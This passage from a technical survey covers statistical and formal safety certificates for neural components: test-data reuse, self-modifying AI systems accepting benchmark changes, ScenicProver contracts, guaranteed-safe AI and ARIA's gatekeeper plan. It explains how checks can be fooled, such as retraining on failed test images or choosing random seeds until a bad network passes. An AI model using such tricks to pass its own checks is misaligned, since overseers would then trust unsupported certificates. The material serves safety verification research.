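The same counting shows how much more data is needed when feedback is more detailed. The table assumes 20 tests on one dataset, with ε = 0.001 and a total δ of 0.01.

| What the engineers learn after each test | Samples needed |
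|---|---|
| nothing until all 20 networks are fixed | 7,598 |
| "fail", and the first pass ends the testing | 7,598 |
| pass or fail, and testing continues | 18,459 |
| one of ten grades | about 48,400 |
| the exact number of errors | about 240,000 |
| which images the network got wrong | no number is enough |

In the last row, each additional image doubles the number of possible reports but makes a network with an error rate of 0.001 only 0.1% less likely to pass. A larger dataset therefore makes the bound worse.

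*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a fixed benchmark. The only feedback the system receives from the paper's method, REUSE, is which change, if any, was accepted. REUSE divides the total error budget among all possible histories, giving larger shares to those with few acceptances. The number of rounds doesn't have to be fixed in advance. With one candidate per round and the vehicle's figures, a network tested after 19 rejections would need 11,333 samples.

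In the experiments, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes that competing methods accepted brought no real improvement, as measured on 50,000 separate examples. The figure for REUSE was 0%, and its final classifiers were within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitors' accuracy. The guarantee holds only if the benchmark influences the proposals solely through the accept-or-reject decisions.

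### Fail, retrain, test again

In practice, engineers often break this condition. Suppose the vehicle's network has a true error rate of 1%. It gets about 46 of 4,603 test images wrong and fails. The engineers add those images to the training data, retrain the network and test it again on the same set. The new network may have memorised those images and still get 1% of new images wrong. It would then pass without an error and receive a certificate for an error rate of 0.001, a tenth of the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson calculation is correct in both rounds, but its assumption of independent test data is false in the second.

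If the engineers see only the word "fail" and stop testing at the first pass, the second row of the table applies. They can then use the same test set for 20 attempts, provided it has 7,598 images instead of 4,603. With 4,603, the probability that some bad network passes could be as high as 20%.

Engineers usually want to see the failures, because these show what to fix. The cleanest way to allow this is to draw fresh data for every attempt. Twenty sets of 7,598 images total 151,960, but engineers may study each set and train on it after its test, and they need fewer sets if an early attempt succeeds. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this approach. It splits the error budget among candidates and metrics by the union bound, and requires freezing each candidate before collecting its audit data.

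*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead allows later rounds to use a few failed cases from earlier ones, but requires stronger results to compensate. A parameter sets how much the reuse may have inflated the scores. The paper does not develop a full model of data reuse from which to derive this parameter, so in a program proof its value would be a separate premise that needs justification.

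### The reusable holdout and optional stopping

Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. It places a program between the engineers and the test data. For each question, such as what a network's error rate is, the program compares the training data's answer with the test data's answer. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the test data. Otherwise it returns the test answer plus random noise. The engineers can ask many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting.

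*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) summarises how the largest error among k answers from n samples grows. Up to constant factors, the error is √(log k / n) if all the questions are fixed in advance. If even one later question may depend on earlier answers, it can rise to √(k / n), and adding calibrated noise reduces it to k^(1/4)/√n. For 400 questions, these expressions are about 2.4/√n, 20/√n and 4.5/√n. The best method also depends on the length of the chain of dependent questions. In one of the paper's experiments, 400 fixed questions were followed by one that depended on their answers, and splitting the data worked best. In another, each of 400 questions depended on the earlier answers, and Gaussian noise reduced the error.

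These methods suit questions such as whether a model's accuracy is 80% or 82%. They need many more samples for rare errors, because they bound the absolute error of an estimate, and halving that bound takes four times as many samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a single error rate to within 0.001 takes 2.3 million samples at δ = 0.01, not counting any extra samples needed to reuse the data. Feldman and Steinke proposed in 2018 to scale the noise to each question's variance, which should help here because rare errors have low variance.

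A different problem arises when the tester keeps drawing new images for one frozen network and decides along the way when to stop. The repair is to use the kind of betting that monitors supermartingale certificates at run time. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is below 0.001:

```
correct estimate:   wealth ← wealth × 0.9998 / 0.999
wrong estimate:     wealth ← wealth × 0.2
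```

As with the run-time monitor, if the true error rate is 0.001 or more, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so the tester can issue the certificate as soon as the wealth reaches 100. This takes 5,754 images if there are no errors, a quarter more than the fixed test, and each error adds about 2,000. Unlike the fixed test, this one allows the tester to look at the results after every image and continue after an error. But each image has to be new to the network, so if the network is retrained, the tester must start again with a wealth of 1 and fresh images.

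### What a proof checker would have to record

A checker that reads only the final certificate cannot detect the problem with the retrained network, because the second test itself contains no errors. Belief Hoare logic partly solves this by recording tests, but its history starts empty, and StatWhy's examples state this as a precondition. If the first test ran earlier in another program, the tool has no record of it. The logic also identifies a dataset by its exact contents, so deleting one image produces a dataset with no history.

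ease.ml/ci keeps a counter for each test set and asks for a new one when its budget runs out. This works only if the developers receive nothing beyond the permitted answers. The checker therefore also needs to know what each network depends on. For every dataset, the record would have to contain at least the following:

```
data         a hash of each image, its source, and overlaps with other sets
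tests        every claim tested, its pass mark and its result, including failures
released     what the engineers learned after each test
dependence   which images and answers influenced each network, threshold or property
budget       the total δ and how it is divided among the possible histories
```

With this record, the checker could reject the retrained network's certificate because 46 of the test images are also in the network's training data. It could also reject a conformal bound if someone had used the calibration runs to choose its region boundaries.

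AdaptFun, which Liu, Qu and colleagues built, can compute part of the dependence record automatically. It reads the text of a data analysis program and calculates an upper limit on the length of the program's longest chain of dependent questions. It tracks dependence through branches as well as values, so it would detect the program that picks one of two datasets by comparing averages, provided the program obtains the averages through recorded queries. It can't track dependence that passes through a person, such as an engineer who looks at the failed images and then changes the training data by hand. To rule that out, the engineers could keep the test set on a separate server that accepts a frozen network and returns one bit.

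## ScenicProver: proofs, tests and assumptions in one safety argument

A safety argument for a whole vehicle has to combine different kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove a short controller correct, but they have to test a camera network, and for the brakes they may have only the supplier's figures. Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025) present ScenicProver, a tool that accepts all three kinds and calculates what they imply for the whole system. They know of no earlier framework that verifies systems with black-box components piece by piece in complex environments. ScenicProver builds on Scenic, a language for programs that generate random scenes for a simulator, such as a stretch of motorway with other cars on it.

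### Contracts about whole runs

A trace records the environment and the values of all components at every step of one simulated run. The Scenic program samples the starting scene, and the simulator samples what happens next in response to the car's actions. Together with the car's software, they determine a single probability distribution over traces.

A contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G. Both are formulas in a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "at the next step". A trace satisfies the contract if G is true or A is false. For the lane-keeping vehicle, a contract might assume that there is no fog and guarantee that every estimate in the run is within half a metre. If a run satisfies the contract with probability at least p, this corresponds to the aHL triple

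```
⊢_(1−p)   run  :  true  ⟹  (A implies G)
```

where "run" includes the draw of the starting scene. Runs that violate A count as successes, so a high p can mislead. If 0.1% of runs are foggy, the contract "in fog, every estimate is good" holds with probability at least 99.9%, even for a network that is always wrong in fog.

A verification procedure receives a confidence level c and returns a bound p. It is sound if

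```
Pr[ p  ≤  probability that a run satisfies the contract ]  ≥  c
```

where the outer probability is over the procedure's own randomness, such as its choice of test runs. In the terms used so far, 1 − p is the failure index β and 1 − c is the confidence failure δ. ScenicProver keeps the two apart throughout.

A testing procedure simulates n runs, counts those that satisfy the contract and returns the lower Clopper–Pearson limit. A proof procedure returns 1 if a proof checker accepts a proof that every trace satisfies the contract, and 0 otherwise. For such proofs, ScenicProver can export contracts to the proof assistant Lean 4, along with components whose code uses only arithmetic and a few functions such as minimum and maximum. Users can also enter an assumption with any p and c they consider justified, and the rules apply to it as if a sound procedure had produced it. ScenicProver outputs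 an assurance case, a tree that shows which tests, proofs and assumptions support the final number.

### The combination rules

| Operation | What it produces | Correctness bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | a weaker contract that follows from the first | p | c |
| Composition | one contract for two connected components | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁ · c₂ |
| Conjunction | one contract that combines two for the same component | p₁ + p₂ − 1 | c₁ · c₂ |
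| Weak merge | one contract that covers the cases of both | m·p₁ + (1 − m)·p₂ | c₁ · c₂ |

Refinement requires a proof that the new contract's assumption implies the old one's, and that every trace satisfying the old contract also satisfies the new one. The composition rule is the union bound again. It adds the failure indices, like aHL's conjunction rule, because 1 − (p₁ + p₂ − 1) = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂). Each contract covers a complete run, so there is no need to multiply by the number of steps.

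Vin and colleagues introduce weak merge, which splits the runs by whether A₁, the first contract's assumption, is true. In the formula, m is the probability of A₁, p₁ is a bound for the runs in which A₁ holds, and p₂ is a bound for the others. If a proof covers the runs in which A₁ holds, p₁ is 1 and only the other runs can fail. A proof with error credits averages the same way and spends no credit on the covered inputs.

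Usually nobody knows m exactly, so the tool combines the split with testing. It draws random scenes and checks A₁ on each. If A₁ depends only on the starting scene, for example on the weather, the tool can count a covered scene as a success without simulating it. It simulates the rest and computes one Clopper–Pearson limit from the total.

### Emergency braking

The first case study is a car that must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar may fail if the car in front is narrow, and the laser may fail in rain or snow. For a car at least 1.8 metres wide in suitable weather, Vin and colleagues assume that the radar and the laser are both accurate to within 0.1 metres. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so it is then accurate too, whatever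 the camera reports. (The formula printed for the filter repeats one of its three terms and isn't quite the median, but the argument still works unless the camera is the second input.)

These conditions cover about 35% of the scenes. Eight hours of simulation on the rest gave a bound of 95.59% for the perception system as a whole. For the brakes, the study assumes that full braking slows the car by a stated amount in at least 99% of runs. Lean proofs show that the controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too small, and that the component contracts together imply the safety contract. The composition is therefore

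```
perception    0.9559     at confidence 0.999
brakes        0.9900     at confidence 0.999

whole car     0.9559 + 0.9900 − 1  =  0.9459
              at confidence 0.999 × 0.999  =  0.998001
```

Without the proof for the 35%, the perception bound after eight hours is 92.55% and the result for the car is 91.55%. The version with the proof already reaches 93.27% after 15 minutes.

The baseline that gave 91.55% also tests only the perception system and adds the same assumed brakes and the same proofs, according to the appendix, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system as a monolith. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of weak merge, and doesn't show what simulating whole runs and checking the distance directly would have achieved. Both versions count every perception error as a failure of the car, even when the other car is far away. A guarantee that rules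 out only harmful errors, as in the perception contracts mentioned earlier, could give a higher bound. More perception testing couldn't raise the result above 99%, because the assumption about the brakes accounts for the other 1%.

The test results of the two analyses also conflict. In the baseline, 220 of 3,594 completed runs (6.1%) violated the perception contract. In the other analysis, 197 of 3,643 simulated runs violated it, but the tool also counted 1,876 covered cases as successes, so the overall rate was 3.6%. Both figures estimate the failure rate of the same contract in the same scenario, yet they differ by more than five standard errors. The baseline's counts give a 99.9% confidence interval for the success rate that ends at about 95.1%, below the other analysis's claimed minimum of 95.59%.

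The numbers would be consistent if the contract failed in about 7% of the scenes that the proof is supposed to cover. In that case, one of the assumed sensor guarantees would be false in the simulator, and the 94.59% would be unsupported even though every Lean proof is correct. The two analyses may also have run different versions of the software. Simulating 100 of the covered scenes would help to settle this, because a 7% failure rate would produce at least one failure with probability 99.9%.

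### A drone in wind

The second case study is a simulated drone that flies along a wall. It must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is far from either. It has two position sensors, one that uses satellites and one that tracks features on the ground. Vin and colleagues assume that both are accurate to within 0.3 metres if satellite reception is good and the wind is light. They also assume that the drone follows its commands closely enough within certain wind limits. Lean proofs then establish the safety contract for all scenes that meet these conditions, about 53% of the total.

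| After 8 hours, at 99.9% confidence | Runs simulated | Cases counted | Failures | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole drone | 1,752 | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Proofs and tests combined | 1,738 | 3,718 | 0 | 99.81% |

Here the baseline tests the complete system. The failure bound halves because the proofs more than double the number of cases the tool can count in the same time. The baseline's runs also give the assumptions some support, since about 930 of those runs should have met the rated conditions and none failed.

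### Tests that share their runs

The rules multiply c₁ and c₂ because Vin and colleagues assume that all verification procedures are independent. But they also point out that each simulation run provides evidence for every contract on the tested components. If two contracts use the same runs, their bounds are generally not independent. Neither case study's final figure depends on combining bounds this way, because each tests only one contract.

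The union bound makes the independence assumption unnecessary. The first bound is wrong with probability at most 1 − c₁ and the second with probability at most 1 − c₂, so both are right with probability at least

```
c₁ + c₂ − 1
```

however the tests depend on each other. For the braking example this is 0.998 instead of 0.998001. For 40 contracts at 99.9% each, it is 0.960 instead of 0.961. The repair works for contracts that engineers fix before they see the runs. Contracts chosen afterwards need the accounting from the previous section.

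### One distribution for every contract

For the lane-keeping vehicle, a certificate for images drawn from D did not cover the images that the loop produces. ScenicProver's rules avoid this mismatch because all contracts refer to the same distribution over traces, the one produced by running the complete loop. Tests therefore run the perception system on the scenes that result from the car's own braking. The rules also allow any dependence between the failures of different components.

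However, changing any component can change the distribution. For example, if a new controller follows other cars more closely, the camera sees them from distances that were rare in the old tests, and the old bound for the unchanged perception system no longer applies. Vin and colleagues motivate their approach by saying that engineers only have to retest or reverify the changed components, which is true of the Lean proofs, because they hold for every trace, but not of tested bounds in general.

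Engineers could reuse some of the old tests by storing the simulator's random draws. If the new controller would have issued the same commands throughout an old run, the new run would be identical and does not need to be simulated. They only have to repeat the runs in which the two controllers differ. The result is a valid test only if they did not use the old runs to design the new controller.

Outside assumptions can bring the mismatch back. Vin and colleagues justify the 99% for the brakes by saying that separate tests could determine it. Those tests have their own distribution of conditions, perhaps all on a dry track, while the simulated scenes include rain and snow. The contract also requires the brakes to work every time they are used in a run. If the supplier's 99% applies to a single use, the union bound guarantees only 90% for a run with ten uses.

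The final contract has its own assumptions, including limits on the speed and acceleration of both cars. The 94.59% is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the car keeps its distance or that one of these assumptions is false. To bound the probability of a collision, a regulator would also need to know how often the assumptions fail.

### Bounds for every input

Probabilistic contracts are older than ScenicProver. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, a contract specifies which inputs vary at random and which are nondeterministic. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) puts probability constraints inside the assumptions and guarantees, much as Ellora does with its conditions. *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, by Hampus and Nyberg, covers continuous time and continuous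 state spaces, gives rules for proving that component contracts imply a system contract, and also uses emergency braking as an example. Vin and colleagues say that recent work on probabilistic contracts deals mainly with the abstract theory, not with methods for verifying that a component meets its contract.

In ScenicProver, the probability is an average over all runs, whereas Hampus and Nyberg, in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, require the bound to hold separately for every input history that satisfies the assumption. In their example, the main generator supplies enough power for the first 6 hours with probability at least 70%. If it has run for at least 3 hours when it first drops out, a backup generator takes over for 2 hours with probability at least 80%. The system should have power for the first 7 hours with probability above 45%.

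ScenicProver's composition rule gives 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5, which is enough. The rule allows for the backup failing only in runs where the main generator lasted 6 hours. A bound that holds for every input history rules this out, because the backup must then succeed with probability at least 0.8 in those runs too, so the system succeeds with probability at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Hampus and Nyberg's algorithm doesn't use the fact that the bound holds for every history. It groups traces by which assumptions and guarantees they satisfy, and checks whether any probabilities for these groups could satisfy the component contracts but violate the system contract. The check uses only averages, so it would return "unknown" for a requirement of 52%.

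Probability bounds that must hold for every input history are less useful for a neural network, because a deterministic network meets its guarantee with probability 0 or 1 on each history, as with the triples for a single network call. A contract that requires 80% on every history therefore requires 100%, which tests on random runs cannot establish. A bound on the average over runs is weaker, but tests can support it.

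### What the tool does not yet cover

ScenicProver works with finite traces, so its bounds hold only until the simulation ends, even for "always" properties. The results are sound only for the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Neither case study tests an actual neural network, because the sensors in both are simple stand-ins that add errors to the true values. The braking example's camera, for instance, adds a little Gaussian noise to the true distance.

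They also plan to add analysis techniques for neural networks. The rule for proofs accepts any proof format that a machine can check, so a network certificate with a checkable proof could enter the safety argument with p = 1. The cross-wind network from the section on local robustness is a natural candidate, but Vehicle doesn't export to Lean 4, so someone would have to write that translation or connect another checker.

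A translation would not be enough for a camera network, because weak merge saves tests only in proportion to m, the probability that a run meets the proven contract's assumption. If that assumption is that every image in the run lies in a ball certified in advance, m is practically 0, so the tool still has to simulate almost every run.

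## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals ask of the verifier

Some researchers want developers to produce a safety argument of this kind before they deploy any powerful AI system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the lane-keeping vehicle, W is the world model, "ok is still true at the end" is the specification, and the proof of the 1% bound is the guarantee.

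In the formal version, S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations, and a world model is a function

```
m : S × A  →  sets of distributions over O × S
```

The specification assigns each policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of staying in the lane. The verifier "computes or estimates" this number and returns a set of possible values, which has to lie within permissible limits. The definition doesn't require the returned set to contain the true value, but a program logic can't do without that requirement. (For verifiers that keep refining their answer, the printed condition makes the set grow over time. It should shrink.)

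### One model, a set or a distribution

The proposal allows a single world model, a set of them, or a distribution over them. Suppose the road is either dry or icy, and the probability that the vehicle leaves its lane during a run is 0.1% on a dry road and 20% on an icy one.

| World model | Bound for the run | What the logic needs |
|---|---|---|
| dry road only | 0.1% | an axiom for each random draw, as in aHL |
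| dry or icy, the same throughout the run | 20% | a precondition that admits both |
| dry or icy, changing at any step | 20% or more | rules for an adversary's choices |
| icy with probability 5%, the same throughout | 1.1% | one random draw before the loop, and averaging |

The function m directly expresses only the first and third rows, because it gives a separate set for each state and action, so nature may choose again at every step. To express the second and fourth rows, the state must include the road's condition, as with the coin's bias θ earlier. Describing a certificate only as "valid for a set of world models" is therefore ambiguous.

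### From tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much it has covered after a finite time, and level 9 requires a bound that the true failure probability never exceeds. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

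A program logic can't use levels 6 and 7, because an estimate that eventually converges may still be wrong when the proof uses it. Even level 8 may not be enough, because the proof still requires a bound on how often the loop visits unchecked states, as it does with supermartingale certificates checked only on samples. Statistical certificates don't fit the scale neatly, because a Clopper–Pearson limit may be false with probability δ and level 9 doesn't allow for that probability.

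An example in the paper shows why δ matters. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would pass the test 37% of the time. At 99% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below 4.6 failures per million miles. They add that the inference also becomes invalid if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

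The proposals also call for a world model that overestimates what can happen, where feasible. For a model with position classes, this means the probability interval for moving from the middle of the lane to its edge must contain the true probability for every exact position in the middle class. A bound proved for the model then also applies to the real system. Because nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, the proposals suggest using a set of possible behaviours, with a guarantee that holds for each.

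The set is hard to choose. If it includes pedestrians who may step in front of the car at any moment, no controller that drives past them at normal speed has a useful bound. Restricting the set to pedestrians who stay on the pavement may give an excellent bound, but that bound doesn't apply if a pedestrian steps off.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, built a programme around these ideas. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within verified limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. A small, formally verified program would check the proofs.

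The properties that the plan wants to certify are close to triples. If A holds at one time, then the probability that B holds at a later time lies in a certain range. For a range from p to q, this corresponds to two aHL triples:

```
⊢_(1−p)   run  :  A  ⟹  B
⊢_q       run  :  A  ⟹  not B
```

Other properties in the plan go beyond aHL. One limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To check this for the vehicle, one would compare each run with a second run in which the controller does nothing, using the same random draws and unknown choices in both. Otherwise an adversary could send a gust of wind in only one run, and the proof would wrongly attribute its effects to the controller. The named choices of Liell-Cock and Staton can express this comparison. Participants at a December 2023 workshop had asked whether variable names could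 help combine probability with unknown choices.

ARIA's call for theory proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), asked for a dissertation-length definition of shared languages for world models, specifications, neural networks and proof certificates. ARIA defined correctness as a bound on harm that holds for all models in a class, and suggested credal sets as a baseline for representing uncertainty. It wanted a language that could check at least two kinds of certificate, such as SMT proofs and reach-avoid supermartingales, and handle a network with 10⁸ parameters without treating it as a black box.

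ARIA also wanted small changes to a component to require only small changes to the proofs. This is hard to achieve for certificates based on tests, because a new controller can invalidate the tests of an unchanged network (see the section on ScenicProver).

The programme has since dropped its plan to spend £18 million on a team to develop the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the needed capabilities would probably arrive without the programme's help. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. The revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the money to tools for formal modelling and verification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less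 likely.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects in *Safeguarded AI*, including projects led by Abate, Giacobbe, Komendantskaya and Staton, whose work earlier sections cover. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by two other project leaders, Capucci and Myers, on combining Lyapunov functions for separate components. But defining the shared language was still a goal in May 2026, and ARIA's project list also describes the definition as an intended output.

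ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is due to end in late 2027. The current call on its programme page seeks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will then attack. Ordinary code is a sensible place to start because it can give premises with index 0. For the same reason, this work will reveal little about how to use certificates for learned components.

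### A bound from a posterior over theories

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider learning a distribution over candidate world models, called theories, from data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) seek a bound on harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true. One way to derive such a bound uses Ville's inequality, which also gave the bounds for supermartingale certificates.

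Take the true theory's prior probability and divide it by its posterior probability. This ratio starts at 1. If the true theory generates the data, the ratio's expected value never rises, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With confidence 1 − δ, therefore,

```
posterior of the true theory  ≥  δ · (its prior)      at every step
```

Suppose there are 1,000 theories with equal prior probabilities, and δ is 0.01. The true theory's posterior then stays at or above 0.00001. A guard can allow an action only if the risk of harm is at most β under every theory with at least that posterior probability. The true theory is one of these, so the real risk of any action the guard allows is at most β.

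The inequality covers all steps at once, so a proof has to include δ only once. If the guard learns during the run, T allowed actions cause harm with probability at most T·β + δ. The data don't have to be independent, and each action may depend on earlier results. The bound also holds whichever theory is true, unlike the posterior confidence that Peper and colleagues calculate for a new environment.

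The true theory must be one of the candidates, each theory must define harm, and the guard must consider every plausible theory. If the unknown quantity is continuous, such as the road's friction, each exact value usually has prior probability 0 and the bound is uninformative. Rounding friction to 1,000 values solves this only if someone bounds the rounding error.

The posterior must be accurate too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approximating it with neural networks or sampling, which should converge as computing power increases. But if the approximation gives the true theory a posterior of 0.000001 when the correct value is 0.00002, the guard excludes that theory. A logic would need a bound on the approximation error, which convergence in the limit doesn't provide.

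### What a certificate would have to carry

Ammann points out that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. For a learned component, the recipient needs to know much more than which network was tested. The table gives a hypothetical example of a complete record for the vehicle's camera network, using the error level from the first section. No existing tool produces the whole record.

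| Field | Entry for the camera network | What present tools can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Component | hashes of the weights and the software that runs them; processor type; 32-bit arithmetic | Vehicle checks a hash of the network file |
| Property | the estimate is within half a metre of the true position | specification languages can state it |
| Inputs | D, defined by a fixed simulator program | Scenic, for simulated scenes; nothing comparable for real roads |
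| Error level and confidence | ε = 5 in 10 million, δ = 0.01 | the Clopper–Pearson calculation |
| Data and history | 9.2 million fresh images, no errors, no earlier test; network frozen beforehand | ease.ml/ci and StatWhy each track part of this |
| World models | from every allowed state and action, each image and position is at most L times as likely as under D; here L = 1 | no practical check for camera images |
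| Horizon | 10,000 steps | the aHL loop rule |
| Evidence | the images, the random seeds and a program that repeats the count | scripts can rerun the test |

If all the entries are correct, a proof checker can use the record without anyone reading the paper behind it. It would add the triple

```
⊢_(L·ε)   (s, o) ~ W(s, a);  est ← net(o)   :   pre  ⟹  good
```

where "pre" describes the allowed states and actions, and would record δ separately. With L = 1, the network adds 0.5% to the failure bound for the whole run. With L = 50, it adds 25%, although the test results are the same. Most of the fields are bookkeeping. The inputs and the world models are the hard ones.

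A test that uses the same software and processor as the vehicle already includes all rounding errors in its result, whereas a proof about real numbers needs a further argument to account for them. As a stretch goal, Dalrymple proposed a tool that turns a verified network into a program that computes exactly the verified function.

A tester who picks the random seed can get a bad network through a test that anyone can rerun. If the network passes with probability 1% on each seed, a tester who tries 100 seeds has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. The tester can then publish only that result, and anyone who reruns the test will see the network pass. Dalrymple's plan suggests checking that the random numbers come from a public beacon, which publishes numbers that nobody can predict or choose. For the camera network, the tester would also have to commit to the network and a particular beacon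 time beforehand.

Ammann imagines a database in which every stored theorem is true if the checker and its axioms are sound. The triple for the camera network would be one of those axioms, so each theorem that depends on it should link to the record. If someone later finds test images in the training data, the database could list every theorem that is no longer supported.

The cross-wind network from the section on local robustness is much easier to certify. The covered inputs and the class of world models are explicit ranges, ε and δ are both 0, and the horizon is unlimited. Certifying it requires no test data. The remaining tasks are to account for rounding and recheck the verifier's proof, and tools exist for parts of both.

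### Objections and replies

A frequent objection is that nobody can write down everything that counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A simpler measure may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once an AI system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Their appendix proposes that an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. They call this definition only a starting point, because someone has to choose the default and assign a value to every outcome.

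They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. They also follow Seshia and colleagues, who argue that a requirement for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. This is true of the vehicle, since "stay in the lane" is easier to define than a correctly interpreted camera image. A general-purpose assistant may have no equally simple requirement for the whole system. A proof with an incomplete specification would then give a precise bound for only some of the possible harms.

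The second objection concerns the world model. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* warns against building simple descriptions of the world into AI, because the world is endlessly complex. Dalrymple agrees and therefore wants a general language in which people and AI systems can build many models, instead of one fixed description, but such a language wouldn't make any particular model accurate.

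Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. They say that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct if ε limits the risk at each step regardless of what happened earlier. If ε limits only the average risk over all runs, the general bound is 1 − nε, which is lower. Either way, keeping the total probability of model error to 1% over 10,000 steps again requires an ε of about one in a million.

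They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would need one. This is less convincing, because an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan and can choose an easy one, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, including actions with unpredictable results. Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets others inspect those assumptions.

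The third objection is scale. ARIA's target of 10⁸ parameters is close to the size of the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, or 1,750 times ARIA's target.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a verifier can check each plan or program that such a network produces, rather than verifying every network directly, much as one can check a chess move against the rules without understanding the player. If the check fails, a small backup controller can take over. Checking outputs may be enough for computer code. Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and the proof checker can stay small even if the AI that finds the proofs is huge.

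A backup controller doesn't avoid the problem, because it also needs an estimate of the vehicle's position. If both controllers rely on the same camera network, a wrong estimate can cause errors in both of them and in the check on their actions. A second sensor helps only if someone can bound how often both sensors fail together. AI systems that are better at finding proofs will not supply that bound, because it depends on facts about roads, weather and sensors that someone has to measure.
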